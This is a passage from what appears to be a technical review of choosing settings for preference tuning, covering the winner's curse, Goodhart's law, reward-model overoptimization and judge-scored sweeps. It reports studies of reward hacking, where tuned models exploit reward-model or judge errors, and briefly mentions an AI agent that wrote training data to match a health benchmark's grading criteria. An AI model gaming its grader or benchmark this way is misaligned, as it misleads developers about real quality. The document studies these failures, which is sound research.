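In their experiments, in which language models rewrote their own instructions, the individual part was 44% to 60% of the error variance. If half of the error variance in the 27-run sweep were individual, e would be 2.5 points, and the winner among equal configurations would score about 55% instead of 57%. If the true win rates also varied with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the winner would score about seven points above the sweep's average, and half of that lead would be real.

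Very similar configurations give similar answers, so their individual errors are small. But their true differences are small too, so testing them on a shared set of prompts doesn't necessarily make it easier to choose the right one.

Hu and Tang checked their predictions on classification and mathematics tasks by comparing the score used for selection with accuracy on 600 other items. In each round, the model wrote four new versions of its instructions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. For versions accepted in the first round, the selection score overstated accuracy by an average of 9.1 points with 16 test items and 0.1 points with 256. The predictions were 9.0 and 1.3. Predictions for individual tasks were sometimes off by several points.

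After many rounds on the same 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the other items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Developers who reuse one benchmark through several rounds of preference tuning face the same kind of growing overestimate, though Hu and Tang did not test preference tuning.

The inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. If the errors are independent, using 800 prompts would lower the winner's win rate in the 27-run sweep from 57% to 53.5%.

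In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the top scores on public leaderboards are inflated by repeatedly drawing random subsets of the test tasks and ranking the models again. Their method allows for any correlation between models on the same task. Correction lowered the top score on AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts, 208 models) from 77.8 to 77.3, and the top score on WildBench, another judged benchmark (988 prompts), by only 0.1 points. The largest correction, 3.9 points, was on a 50-task test of instruction following.

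These corrections are modest, but models on a leaderboard usually differ more from one another than runs in a sweep do. The estimates also leave out the randomness in generating answers and in the judge's verdicts.

A developer can more easily get a score without the upward bias from selection by scoring the winner again on prompts that weren't used to select it. This can't correct a wrong choice, however. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes how well the winning version did from how well the whole tuning procedure would do if repeated on new data. A published claim that β = 0.01 is the best setting is closer to a claim about the procedure. The claim also depends on the random seed of the training run, and only repeated training can average out the seed's effect.

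This kind of noise makes published win rates too high and leads to some wrong choices of settings. It does not systematically favor any one kind of answer, so it gives no reason to expect the chosen settings to produce longer or more flattering answers.

### Errors that more prompts cannot remove

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a case in which the usual precautions fail. A statistical model predicts the outcome of a treatment at any strength from 0 to 1. It is accurate on average over randomly assigned strengths, and the analyst evaluates the chosen strength with separate data. The model predicts the best outcome at maximum strength, about as good as the best attainable, but the true outcome there is zero. Separate data do not help because the model is wrong in the region that the optimization selects.

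Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes this kind of failure, in which a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart is what happens when the proxy equals the true value plus unrelated noise. Selecting for a high score then also selects for high noise. Gao and colleagues give the expected true value V of something with proxy score p:

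E[V | p] = E[V] + ( p − E[V] − E[noise] ) × Var(V) / ( Var(V) + Var(noise) )

This is exact if V and the noise are independent and normally distributed. If their variances are also equal, a configuration that scores ten points above average on the proxy has a true value that is, on average, only five points above average. The noise can come from a small sample, in which case this is the winner's curse again. It can also come from a consistent quirk in how the proxy scores particular answers, which adding more prompts does not remove.

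Under this formula, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true value, so the highest-scoring configuration is still the best choice. Gao and colleagues, using a larger reward model in place of people to measure true quality, saw it fall while the proxy score rose. They concluded that this simple kind of noise could not be the whole explanation. Even with pure noise, the ranking can be wrong if some scores are noisier than others. A configuration with a slightly lower but more reliable score may then be the better choice.

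Extremal Goodhart explains the decline better. It occurs when optimization pushes the model outside the range where people tested the proxy and it worked well. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and a heavily tuned model will go past the length at which this stops being true. They suspect that extremal Goodhart caused most of the decline they measured. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the regressional type to interpolation and the extremal type to extrapolation, and notes that extremal failures are harder to foresee because behaviour changes abruptly. In a sweep, the configurations that move furthest from the reference model are most at risk of this failure.

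In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated only because something else causes both. For example, informative answers tend to be long and people tend to like them, so length predicts approval. Padding an answer then raises its score without helping the reader. On its own, this wastes effort but doesn't necessarily do harm.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when a second party with its own goals exploits the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this. Today the second party could be the AI agent that runs the sweep, like the one that wrote training data to match a health benchmark's grading criteria.

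### Rare answers with enormous scores

The KL penalty is meant to keep the model in the range where the reward model is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors, though rare, are much more common than under a normal distribution. A model can then have an arbitrarily high average reward while barely differing from the reference model and being no more useful.

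Suppose the chance that the reward model overrates an answer by more than z points is 1/z³. Answers overrated by more than 1,000 points then occur once in a billion. If tuning raises their frequency to one in a thousand, the average reward rises by more than a point, while the KL divergence is only about 0.013 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalty is less than a thousandth of a point. The other 999 answers in every thousand are as good or bad as before. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, a one-point rise through errors alone would require a KL divergence of at least 0.5 nats.

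A developer who looked only at reward and KL divergence would think such a run excellent. The huge rewards would barely affect its win rate, because one answer in a thousand can change it by at most 0.1 percentage points, however large the reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prefer average reward because it is sensitive to magnitude, but that sensitivity also exposes it to rare, huge errors. Kwa and colleagues mention capping the reward as a remedy, though this ignores real differences above the cap.

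There is little sign that this happens with actual reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Their scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for text that the larger model would greatly overrate. The highest-scoring string they found scored only about two points above a chat model's average. It was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require around 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02 points. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and newer reward models may behave differently.

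If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, then in theory true quality keeps rising as β approaches zero, without limit if quality itself has no upper bound. This can fail when the errors are not independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues construct a proxy that is right on average at every level of quality but makes errors only on mediocre answers. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers that the proxy happens to overrate, and strong selection brings no improvement over the average. Kwa and colleagues think a link between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall even though reward models seem to be light-tailed.

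The three-answer example has such a link. The proxy scores the plain and detailed answers correctly but overrates the flattering answer, the worst of the three, by four points. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the damage from an error grows exponentially with its size divided by β. Compared with tuning on the true values, the four-point error multiplies the flattering answer's weight by about 55 at β = 1 and by more than 160,000 at β = 1/3.

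### Judges that share the reward model's errors

Scoring the sweep with a judge helps only if the judge's errors differ from those of the reward model used to train the models. In the three-answer example, a judge that correctly gives the flattering answer −2 would choose 1/β = 1, the best row of the table. A judge that makes half of the reward model's error would give that answer 0. Its average scores for the four rows would be 0.39, 0.61, 0.72 and 0.63, so it would choose 1/β = 2, where the true value is 0.44. A judge that makes the whole error would choose 1/β = 3, where the true value is slightly negative.

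Even the half-mistaken judge's scores peak inside the grid, so a score that rises and then falls doesn't prove that the developer has found the right setting. It shows only that the judge and the training reward differ in some way.

Averaging the scores of several reward models or judges removes the errors they make separately, but not the errors they share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as the number of reward models grows, the result approaches that of tuning on their common average, so if that average is wrong, tuning converges to the wrong model. They point out that developers often build such groups by fine-tuning the same base model, which makes shared errors likely. Zephyr's developers had a similar problem because they relied on GPT-4 for both training and selection. Meta compared its own reward models with a more general one, but both kinds would have agreed if they had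 all overrated long answers.

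## Experiments in which a larger reward model stands in for people

To find the point where quality starts to fall, researchers need ratings of true quality at many stages of many training runs. Few can pay people for that many ratings, so most measurements come from simulations in which a large *gold reward model* provides the ratings instead.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI established the design of these experiments in 2022. Their gold model, the reward model that stood in for people, had 6 billion parameters and was trained on human comparisons from the InstructGPT project. A language model wrote pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, and the gold model marked the answer it scored higher in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers held back 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a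 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, with PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the proxy and gold scores as its answers moved away from those of the starting model.

One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy gave its highest score to "A sponge". Out of a hundred, it gave its highest score to a sentence about a tornado. The top answer's proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while its gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. As the number of answers grows, the gold score fluctuates on a single prompt, but its average over many prompts rises and then falls smoothly.

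### Where the gold score peaks

Gao and colleagues measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. If the starting model's average score is zero, these curves fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d (a − b log d)

The researchers fitted the constants a and b separately for each method. Roughly, a describes how fast quality improves at first and b how strongly overoptimization reduces it. They chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

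Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero:

best-of-n: a − 2bd = 0, so d = a/(2b), and the gold score there is a²/(4b)

reinforcement learning: a − b log d − b = 0, so log d = a/b − 1, and the gold score there is b × d

The proxy score keeps rising, eventually roughly linearly with d, so a developer who watches only that score sees no reason to stop.

The second result translates into a number of training steps, because d grew roughly in proportion to the steps in runs without a KL penalty. If a run lasts x times as long as the best run, the fitted curve gives it a fraction x(1 − log x) of the best possible gain:

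| Length of run, relative to the best length | Share of the peak gain in gold score |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 89% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 2.7 | about 0% |
| 3 | −30% |

Stopping at half the best training length loses 15% of the gain, while training for twice the best length loses 39%. At 2.7 times the best length, the model returns to its starting quality. If a developer is unsure of the best length, it is therefore safer to stop early.

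The best run length differs between reward models. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for every proxy size, while b fell as the proxies got larger. If a/b starts at 2 and b falls by a third, a/b rises to 3 and the peak moves from about 7 nats of KL divergence to about 55. Training against the smaller proxy for the number of steps tuned on the larger one would then go far past the peak.

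More comparisons also helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons clearly raised the gold score, while going over the same ones four times made no difference. The size of the language model hardly affected where the gold score peaked. A 6-billion-parameter model peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the 1.2-billion one, although the larger model had less to gain.

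### What a KL penalty buys

Gao and colleagues found that, at any given distance from the starting model, a larger KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The gold score depended only on the distance, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They therefore ran nearly all their experiments without one. They warned that this result could be sensitive to other settings, which matters because they mostly used default values for PPO.

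The higher proxy score is unsurprising, since the penalized objective favours getting as much proxy reward as possible per unit of drift. But it exposes a problem with the common practice of plotting reward against KL divergence and preferring the method with the higher curve. In this experiment, that comparison would have favoured the penalized runs, even though their answers were no better at the same KL divergence.

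Other sources rate the KL penalty more highly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the usual way to prevent exploitation of the reward model's errors, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) provides experimental support. The experiments included a search for the best strength of each kind of restraint at each model size. Reinforcement learning with no restraint usually improved only modestly on the supervised fine-tuned model, while a tuned KL penalty worked "decently well". Gradient regularization, which penalizes steep gradients instead of drift, did best in most cases, and its advantage over the KL penalty was clearest when the reward model was weak.

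These results don't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues, who claim that penalized and unpenalized runs are equally good at the same distance. If an unpenalized run goes past its peak, a penalized run with the same number of steps can easily finish ahead of it. The gradient regularization study did not include early stopping among its four alternatives.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the penalty on newer models. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the verdicts of a 14-billion-parameter judge, once without a penalty and once with each of four penalty weights (0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1). When a much larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, evaluated the results, all five models, including the one trained without a penalty, had exploited the training judge's weaknesses to a similar degree.

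*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far a bad proxy can move the model but doesn't improve the proxy. The penalty can also do harm. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), models trained against an automatic checker that also accepted some cheating answers. In one setting, training made cheating rarer among accepted answers. Raising the penalty weight β to 0.3 cancelled that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it held the model to the starting model's mix of honest and cheating answers.

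Overall, the evidence supports using the penalty to stop a model from drifting too far, but gives little reason to think it makes the drift itself more useful. A sweep over β therefore largely repeats a sweep over the number of training steps.

### The same hump without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in their 2024 study of direct preference methods. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO or one of two related methods, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 replaced the gold reward model and compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

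For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. Most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with a weak constraint did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, after about 180 of 720 steps, and then got worse as their KL divergence grew. A developer who evaluated only the finished models would have missed the best checkpoints of these runs. Each win rate was measured on 256 prompts, with a standard error of about three percentage points, so the exact position of any one peak is uncertain. The rise and fall is more certain, since it also appeared with DPO and SLiC on a Gemma model trained on dialogue.

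The 1-billion-parameter models drifted furthest and showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately. IPO was less prone to overoptimization than the other two methods. Its loss is lowest at a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected answers, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. At the same β, IPO generally drifted less, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of KL divergence, did about equally well. They had found that shape for best-of-n. The data therefore support a curve in which win rates rise and then fall, but don't determine its exact form. Among models of the same size, neither training loss nor accuracy at ranking preference pairs predicted win rate well.

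Rafailov and colleagues explain that a method can overoptimize without a reward model because the preference pairs leave most of the model's behaviour undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, all equally likely under the reference model, and the data contain one pair that prefers the first to the second and another that prefers the second to the first. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of those two answers' probabilities, so it is the same whether the model gives each of them half the probability or gives them tiny, equal shares and nearly all the rest to the third, which nobody has rated. In a small simulation with a single preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, with similar trends at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

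GPT-4 is also the kind of judge that developers use to choose settings, so the study shows that such a judge can detect the decline that doesn't appear in DPO's loss. It can't establish that people would rate the same checkpoint highest.

### Retraining the reward model

Instead of stopping at the peak, developers can collect new preferences on the tuned model's answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve would predict for this. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and a and b stay the same, adding up the rounds gives

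gold score = d (a − b log d + b log k)

The peak is then k times as far away and k times as high. Gao and colleagues expected this to fail beyond some number of rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 410-million-parameter language model trained for 6,000 PPO steps. The proxy reward models had only 70 or 160 million parameters. The researchers repeated most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

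In the first round, the gold score turned negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence when each round restarted from the supervised fine-tuned model. The best recipe combined those restarts with a reward model trained on the preferences from all rounds so far. The gains shrank after the third round, though, and every method tried, including averaging several reward models, left a small amount of overoptimization after the fourth.

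Continuing from the previous round's model worked much worse: the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Partly undoing the previous round's training before continuing helped on average, but did not fix the runs that had overoptimized badly.

The results don't fit well with a gain that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but they are an imperfect test of the formula because it assumes short rounds that build on one another. These rounds were long enough to overoptimize, and the most successful version started afresh each time. The results suggest that choosing too many steps in an early round can do more harm than losing that round's gains, because later training may not repair the damage.

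### Replications with current models

In 2026, Aouad and colleagues repeated the best-of-n part of the original design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could reach. This score grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The same pattern held when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels, and when they reweighted stored answers to imitate training with a KL penalty. They didn't train a language model against the proxies.

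Their theory suggests that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, by about 0.7 nats for each doubling. A β chosen in a pilot with little preference data may therefore be slightly too high for the full dataset.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models on creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Reddit votes for stories and used it as the gold judge. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its labels and used them to supply the preferences for an online form of DPO, in which the model being trained keeps writing new pairs of answers for the judge to compare.

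In a sweep over β from 0.1 down to 0.002, the smallest value also scored best with the gold judge. The peak gold Elo rating rose from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002, with one small reversal in between. The hump in gold ratings may lie at still smaller values or in longer runs, which the sweep did not cover.

A longer run at β = 0.02, using a training judge that wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, did show overoptimization. Between steps 320 and 460, the judge's rating of the model rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while the model's gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The gold rating was noisy, dropping 76 points in the last ten steps alone, but the overall decline was much larger. Choosing between these checkpoints by the training judge's rating would have meant keeping the later, worse model.

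A more accurate judge wasn't necessarily safer to train against. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold labels more often on a fixed set of story pairs, but judges that gave only a verdict produced the higher-rated model in seven of eight matched comparisons. Even for a single reasoning judge, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better model than a later one with 82.3%. A developer who tests a proxy on stored comparisons therefore learns little about how far to trust it to guide training.

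### Errors that the gold model shares

None of these experiments can measure how far the gold model departs from people's judgments, because they compare the proxy only with the gold model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that reward models' errors may be strongly correlated. Their gold model and proxies shared the GPT-3 architecture, and the proxies were trained on the gold model's labels. If the gold model overrates long or flattering answers, the proxies learn to do the same, and the experiment counts the resulting answers as an improvement. The gold score may then keep rising after people's ratings would have begun to fall.

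Out of 30,000 answers to the riddle, for example, the proxy chose one that describes a pothole as a structural vulnerability that lets water in. The gold model scored that answer 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48.

The gold score can also be too low. A heavily tuned model writes text unlike the answers the gold model was trained on, so a very low gold score may be as unreliable as a very high proxy score. The hump is unlikely to be only an artefact of this, because OpenAI had seen human ratings of summaries rise and fall in a similar way in 2020, but its position and height are less certain. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model from a different family, which removes the shared architecture, but the proxies still learn any errors in the gold labels.

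Raychev and colleagues found signs of such errors in their own gold judge. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the checkpoint that the gold judge rated highest began with the same line. A judge that is given one pair of stories at a time cannot detect this repetition, though a regular user would notice it.

They also asked a second judge, a model with 235 billion parameters, to compare the stories from verdict-only and reasoning judges in two settings. Based on the gold ratings, the verdict-only side should have won about 68% of comparisons in one setting and 82% in the other. The second judge gave it 17 wins out of 40 (43%) in the first and 25 out of 40 (63%) in the second. Those samples are small, but both results fall short of the gold prediction by more than chance would easily explain. The second judge was itself a Qwen3 model.

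## Sweeps scored by language-model judges

Few developers have a gold reward model, so they often have a general language model compare the answers instead. They then need to know which settings win and whether the same ones would win with another judge, model or dataset. Mahadik and colleagues tested most of this in a DPO study published in October 2026.

They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 259,000 preference pairs, in a single pass of about 2,030 steps. They tried the same nine combinations of learning rate and β on every model, plus between one and nine more per size, mostly to cover promising learning rates.

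The researchers ran eleven tests on each finished model, four of which use a judge. On Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, the judge compares the model's answers with those of its own starting checkpoint. On AlpacaEval, it compares them with GPT-4's, which gives a length-controlled win rate. The fourth is an Elo rating against a pool of other models. The remaining seven tests are scored using fixed answers or rules, and cover science, mathematics, common sense, truthfulness and following explicit instructions. To combine tests with different scales, the researchers converted each score to standard deviations above or below the average for that model size, then averaged the results within each group.

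### The winning settings

The table shows the best learning rate (in millionths) and β at each size, with Qwen3-Next-80B as the judge.

| Model size | Best on the four judged tests | Best on the seven fixed-answer tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 8, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.04 |
| 1.7 billion | 4, β = 0.02 | 8, β = 0.01 |
| 4 billion | 0.4, β = 0.01 | 2, β = 0.01 |
| 8 billion | 0.4, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.01 |
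| 14 billion | 0.4, β = 0.01 | 4, β = 0.02 |

At the three largest sizes, the learning rates that scored best with the judge were five to ten times lower than those that scored best on the fixed-answer tests. If judges simply rewarded distance from the reference model, the highest learning rates should have won. However, the small β allows more movement away from the reference model, and Mahadik and colleagues don't report KL divergence, so the actual distance is unknown.

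The evidence for β = 0.01 is limited. It was the smallest value tried, and at 0.6 and 4 billion parameters the researchers tested the winning learning rate with no other β. The value 0.01 beat 0.02 and 0.04 at the winning learning rate only at 8 and 14 billion. The best learning rate is also uncertain at 4 and 8 billion, where the winning rate, 4 × 10⁻⁷, was the lowest tested. At 14 billion, two rates below the winning one did worse.

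### A second judge and other benchmarks

The researchers had a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, read the same answers with the same instructions, then compared how the two judges ranked the nine shared configurations. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For the combined score of the four judged tests, the correlation was between 0.90 and 0.98 at every model size from 1.7 billion parameters up. At 0.6 billion it was −0.27, perhaps because the answers of such small models differ too little for a judge to tell them apart.

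The judges agreed less on individual benchmarks. At 14 billion parameters, the correlation between them was only 0.45 on MT-Bench, which could easily arise by chance with nine configurations. A developer who uses one judged benchmark may therefore choose settings that another judge would rate poorly. Averaging several benchmarks reduces that risk. Agreement does not show that either judge is right, because the two may share biases, as Mahadik and colleagues note.

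The judged tests also correlated with one another much more strongly than the fixed-answer tests did. Across the five sizes, the average correlation between pairs of tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 for judged tests and from −0.10 to 0.27 for fixed-answer tests. The low correlation among fixed-answer tests is partly to be expected, since settings that improve mathematics may not improve common sense.

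On Llama 3.1 8B, however, AlpacaEval's ranking of the nine configurations correlated negatively with the rankings from Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and the Elo rating, which were almost identical to one another, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.95. Mahadik and colleagues suspect this is because AlpacaEval's judge gives its verdict in a single token, without writing out any reasons. Another possible cause, which they didn't test, is that AlpacaEval is the only one of the four with a length-controlled score.

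### Moving settings to another model or dataset

Tuning a small model and reusing its settings on a larger one is a common way to save money, but it often failed in this study. The judged rankings of the shared configurations agreed between the 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameter models, and also among the three larger models. Every correlation between the rankings of a model in one group and a model in the other was negative, from −0.13 to −0.72.

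Reusing settings was not safer between models closer in size. On the researchers' regret scale (0 is best, 1 is worst), with all eleven tests counted, the best settings at 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.997 when applied at 4 billion, while the best at 0.6 billion scored 0.29 at 8 billion. The direction of transfer also mattered, with a regret of 0.78 from 4 to 14 billion and 0.25 from 14 to 4 billion. Similarly sized models from different families did not reliably agree either. The rankings for Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of −0.40.

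Changing the preference data could be just as harmful. The researchers repeated the nine-run grid on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 pairs based on GPT-4's ratings, with the same starting checkpoints and tests. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best configuration on each dataset was the worst on the other. The best configurations on UltraFeedback used the highest learning rate tested at every size, and the highest β at all but the smallest. One pass through UltraFeedback takes only 469 steps, which might explain the higher learning rate, but it doesn't explain the higher β, which keeps the model closer to its starting checkpoint.

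Mahadik and colleagues suggest treating a configuration from another model or dataset as the starting point for a small new search over learning rate and β together, rather than as a default. They recommend extending the search range if the best configuration lies at its edge, and warn against using very small models as stand-ins for larger ones.

The study's main weakness is that each configuration has only one training run. A second random seed might change some of the rankings, particularly where scores are close. But the rankings are unlikely to be pure noise, because the configurations ranked similarly across separately trained models within each size group.

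### Choosing before training ends

Short runs of the target model were a better guide to its best settings than full runs of a different model. After 600 steps, about 30% of training, the ranking by all eleven tests correlated with the final ranking at between 0.63 and 0.90. At 4 billion parameters, the settings that led at that point also produced the best final model, whereas the settings that won at 1.7 billion would have been about the worst choice.

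A fixed early cut-off is still risky. On UltraFeedback, the judged ranking of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's runs at step 96 had a correlation of only 0.08 with the final ranking, but by step 144 the correlation was 0.72. Mahadik and colleagues therefore recommend using early scores to decide which runs to train further, not to choose the best one.

They also tried searching by validation loss, the DPO loss on preference pairs held out from training. In a preliminary experiment with differently trained starting checkpoints, an automatic search made 20 attempts per model size, using earlier losses to propose new settings. At 4 billion parameters, the run with the lowest loss ranked first of 19 on the fixed-answer tests and sixteenth on the judged ones. Its learning rate was 26 millionths, 65 times that of the judged winner in the main grid. Across sizes, the lowest-loss runs had an average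 regret of 0.16 on fixed-answer tests and 0.39 on judged tests. A developer who replaces the judge with validation loss may therefore choose much more aggressive settings.

Adaptive search, which uses earlier results to decide what to try next, can also optimize the judged score directly. The researchers simulated several such methods by interpolating between their recorded runs. Given the time of eight full runs, with two running in parallel, the most consistent method beat random search by 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations on the judged tests. Given the time of one run, no method did detectably better than random search. Stronger search finds settings that the judge rates higher, but it doesn't show whether the gain comes from better quality or from the judge's errors.

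### Do better methods survive better tuning?

Many papers proposing an alternative to DPO compare a carefully tuned version of the new method with DPO at default settings. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tuned eight direct preference methods, trying at least six values of β for each and usually four learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁶.

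The differences between methods nearly disappeared when a 3-billion-parameter Llama model summarized Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged the summaries of 500 test posts. Seven of the eight methods won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons and ASFT won 87.2%, while the starting model won 35.6%. ASFT originally had no β, and Gorbatovski and colleagues found that adding and tuning one raised its win rate by 43.4 points.

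On general chat, the methods again performed similarly with the 3-billion model but still differed with larger ones. The researchers divide the eight methods into two groups. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO use losses that depend on the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, while the other four raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected answer's score separately. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gap-based methods scored between 19.0% and 21.5% on Arena-Hard, and the others between 13.5% and 17.3%. If the methods were divided into two groups of four at random, the chance that every method in the first group would outscore every method in the second is 1 in 70.

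The split is unlikely to come from lucky settings, since it also appeared when the researchers averaged each method's three best configurations on AlpacaEval. It appeared again with Mistral 7B. On mathematics problems, which need no judge, the gap-based methods did as well as the others or better. Tuning removed many of the differences between methods, but the split on judged benchmarks remained.

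Within the gap-based group, the order depends on the experiment. DPO and IPO scored 19.0% and 19.1% on Arena-Hard with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while IPO had the best length-controlled win rate of any method with Mistral. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2025) searched settings for DPO and IPO separately and found DPO better on AlpacaEval. When a margin term used in SimPO was added to DPO, the score fell steadily as the margin grew.

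Gorbatovski and colleagues' best values of β for DPO were 0.05 for summaries and, for chat, 0.01 with the 3-billion-parameter model, 0.005 with Mistral and 0.003 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The weakest penalty in the grid, 0.001, never had the best automated score. The best chat values are still far below the 0.05 that Huang and colleagues used.

### The best run and a typical run

Most users don't have the compute for a search of this size, so Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, asked how well each method does when the settings are good but not the best. They used about 86,000 GPU hours to tune Phi-3 Medium with DPO, SimPO and a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the answer. A reward model scored the answers, so the win rates measure how often it scored one answer above another.

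At their best settings, the three methods earned almost equal average rewards, within 0.05 points of one another. DPO's best model won 47.5% of its comparisons with SimPO's best and lost 51.1%. The researchers then compared the runs at the 75th percentile, which did better than three quarters of the runs with the same method. DPO won 44.3% of these comparisons with SimPO. The researchers describe this as a sharp drop, though it was about three points in that comparison.

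Part of the drop may come from the grid. Many DPO runs barely improved on the starting model, and Ahrabian and colleagues tested β up to 0.5, which is very restrictive. A narrower range would have raised DPO's 75th percentile without changing the method. Smaller values of β gave higher but more variable rewards, and they recommend 0.05 as a compromise. A developer who trains only two or three models with a small β may therefore fall well short of the best result.

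### Peak win rate and peak accuracy

A judge compares the style and content of answers to chat prompts, so it may miss a decline in the model's other abilities. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, Najafi and Fyshe (2025) trained models with three values of β (0.01, 0.05 and 0.5) for five epochs each. For both DPO and their own new method, they reported the model with the highest win rate and the one with the highest average accuracy on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. The length-controlled win rate compares the tuned model with its starting checkpoint and averages the verdicts of GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

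These are their results for DPO:

| Model | Most accurate version: accuracy | Its win rate | Version with highest win rate: accuracy | Its win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM2 360M | 36.6% | 57.1% | 35.0% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.7% | 46.6% | 43.7% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.2% | 64.0% | 57.4% | 64.5% |

For the smallest model in the table, choosing settings by win rate raises the win rate by almost 15 points and lowers accuracy by 1.6 points, a trade many developers would accept. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it raises the win rate by half a point and lowers accuracy by 1.8 points. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 64% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a developer who looked only at the win rate would have given up accuracy for a gain that could easily be noise.

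Najafi and Fyshe also tried choosing β by how often the model ranked held-out preference pairs correctly. By that measure, 0.01 was best every time. But how well DPO did at that β depended heavily on the number of epochs. With the 360-million-parameter model, its win rate was 71.8% after one epoch and 53.2% after five. With the 1-billion-parameter model, it fell from about 45% to 12%. Because Najafi and Fyshe averaged the results from their two judges, they don't show whether using either judge alone would have led to the same choice of model.

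### What judge errors do to a win rate

Even random mistakes by a judge make configurations look more alike than they are. Suppose the judge is right with probability a, regardless of what the answers are like, and the true win rate is w. Then

measured win rate = a × w + (1 − a) × (1 − w) = (1 − a) + (2a − 1) × w

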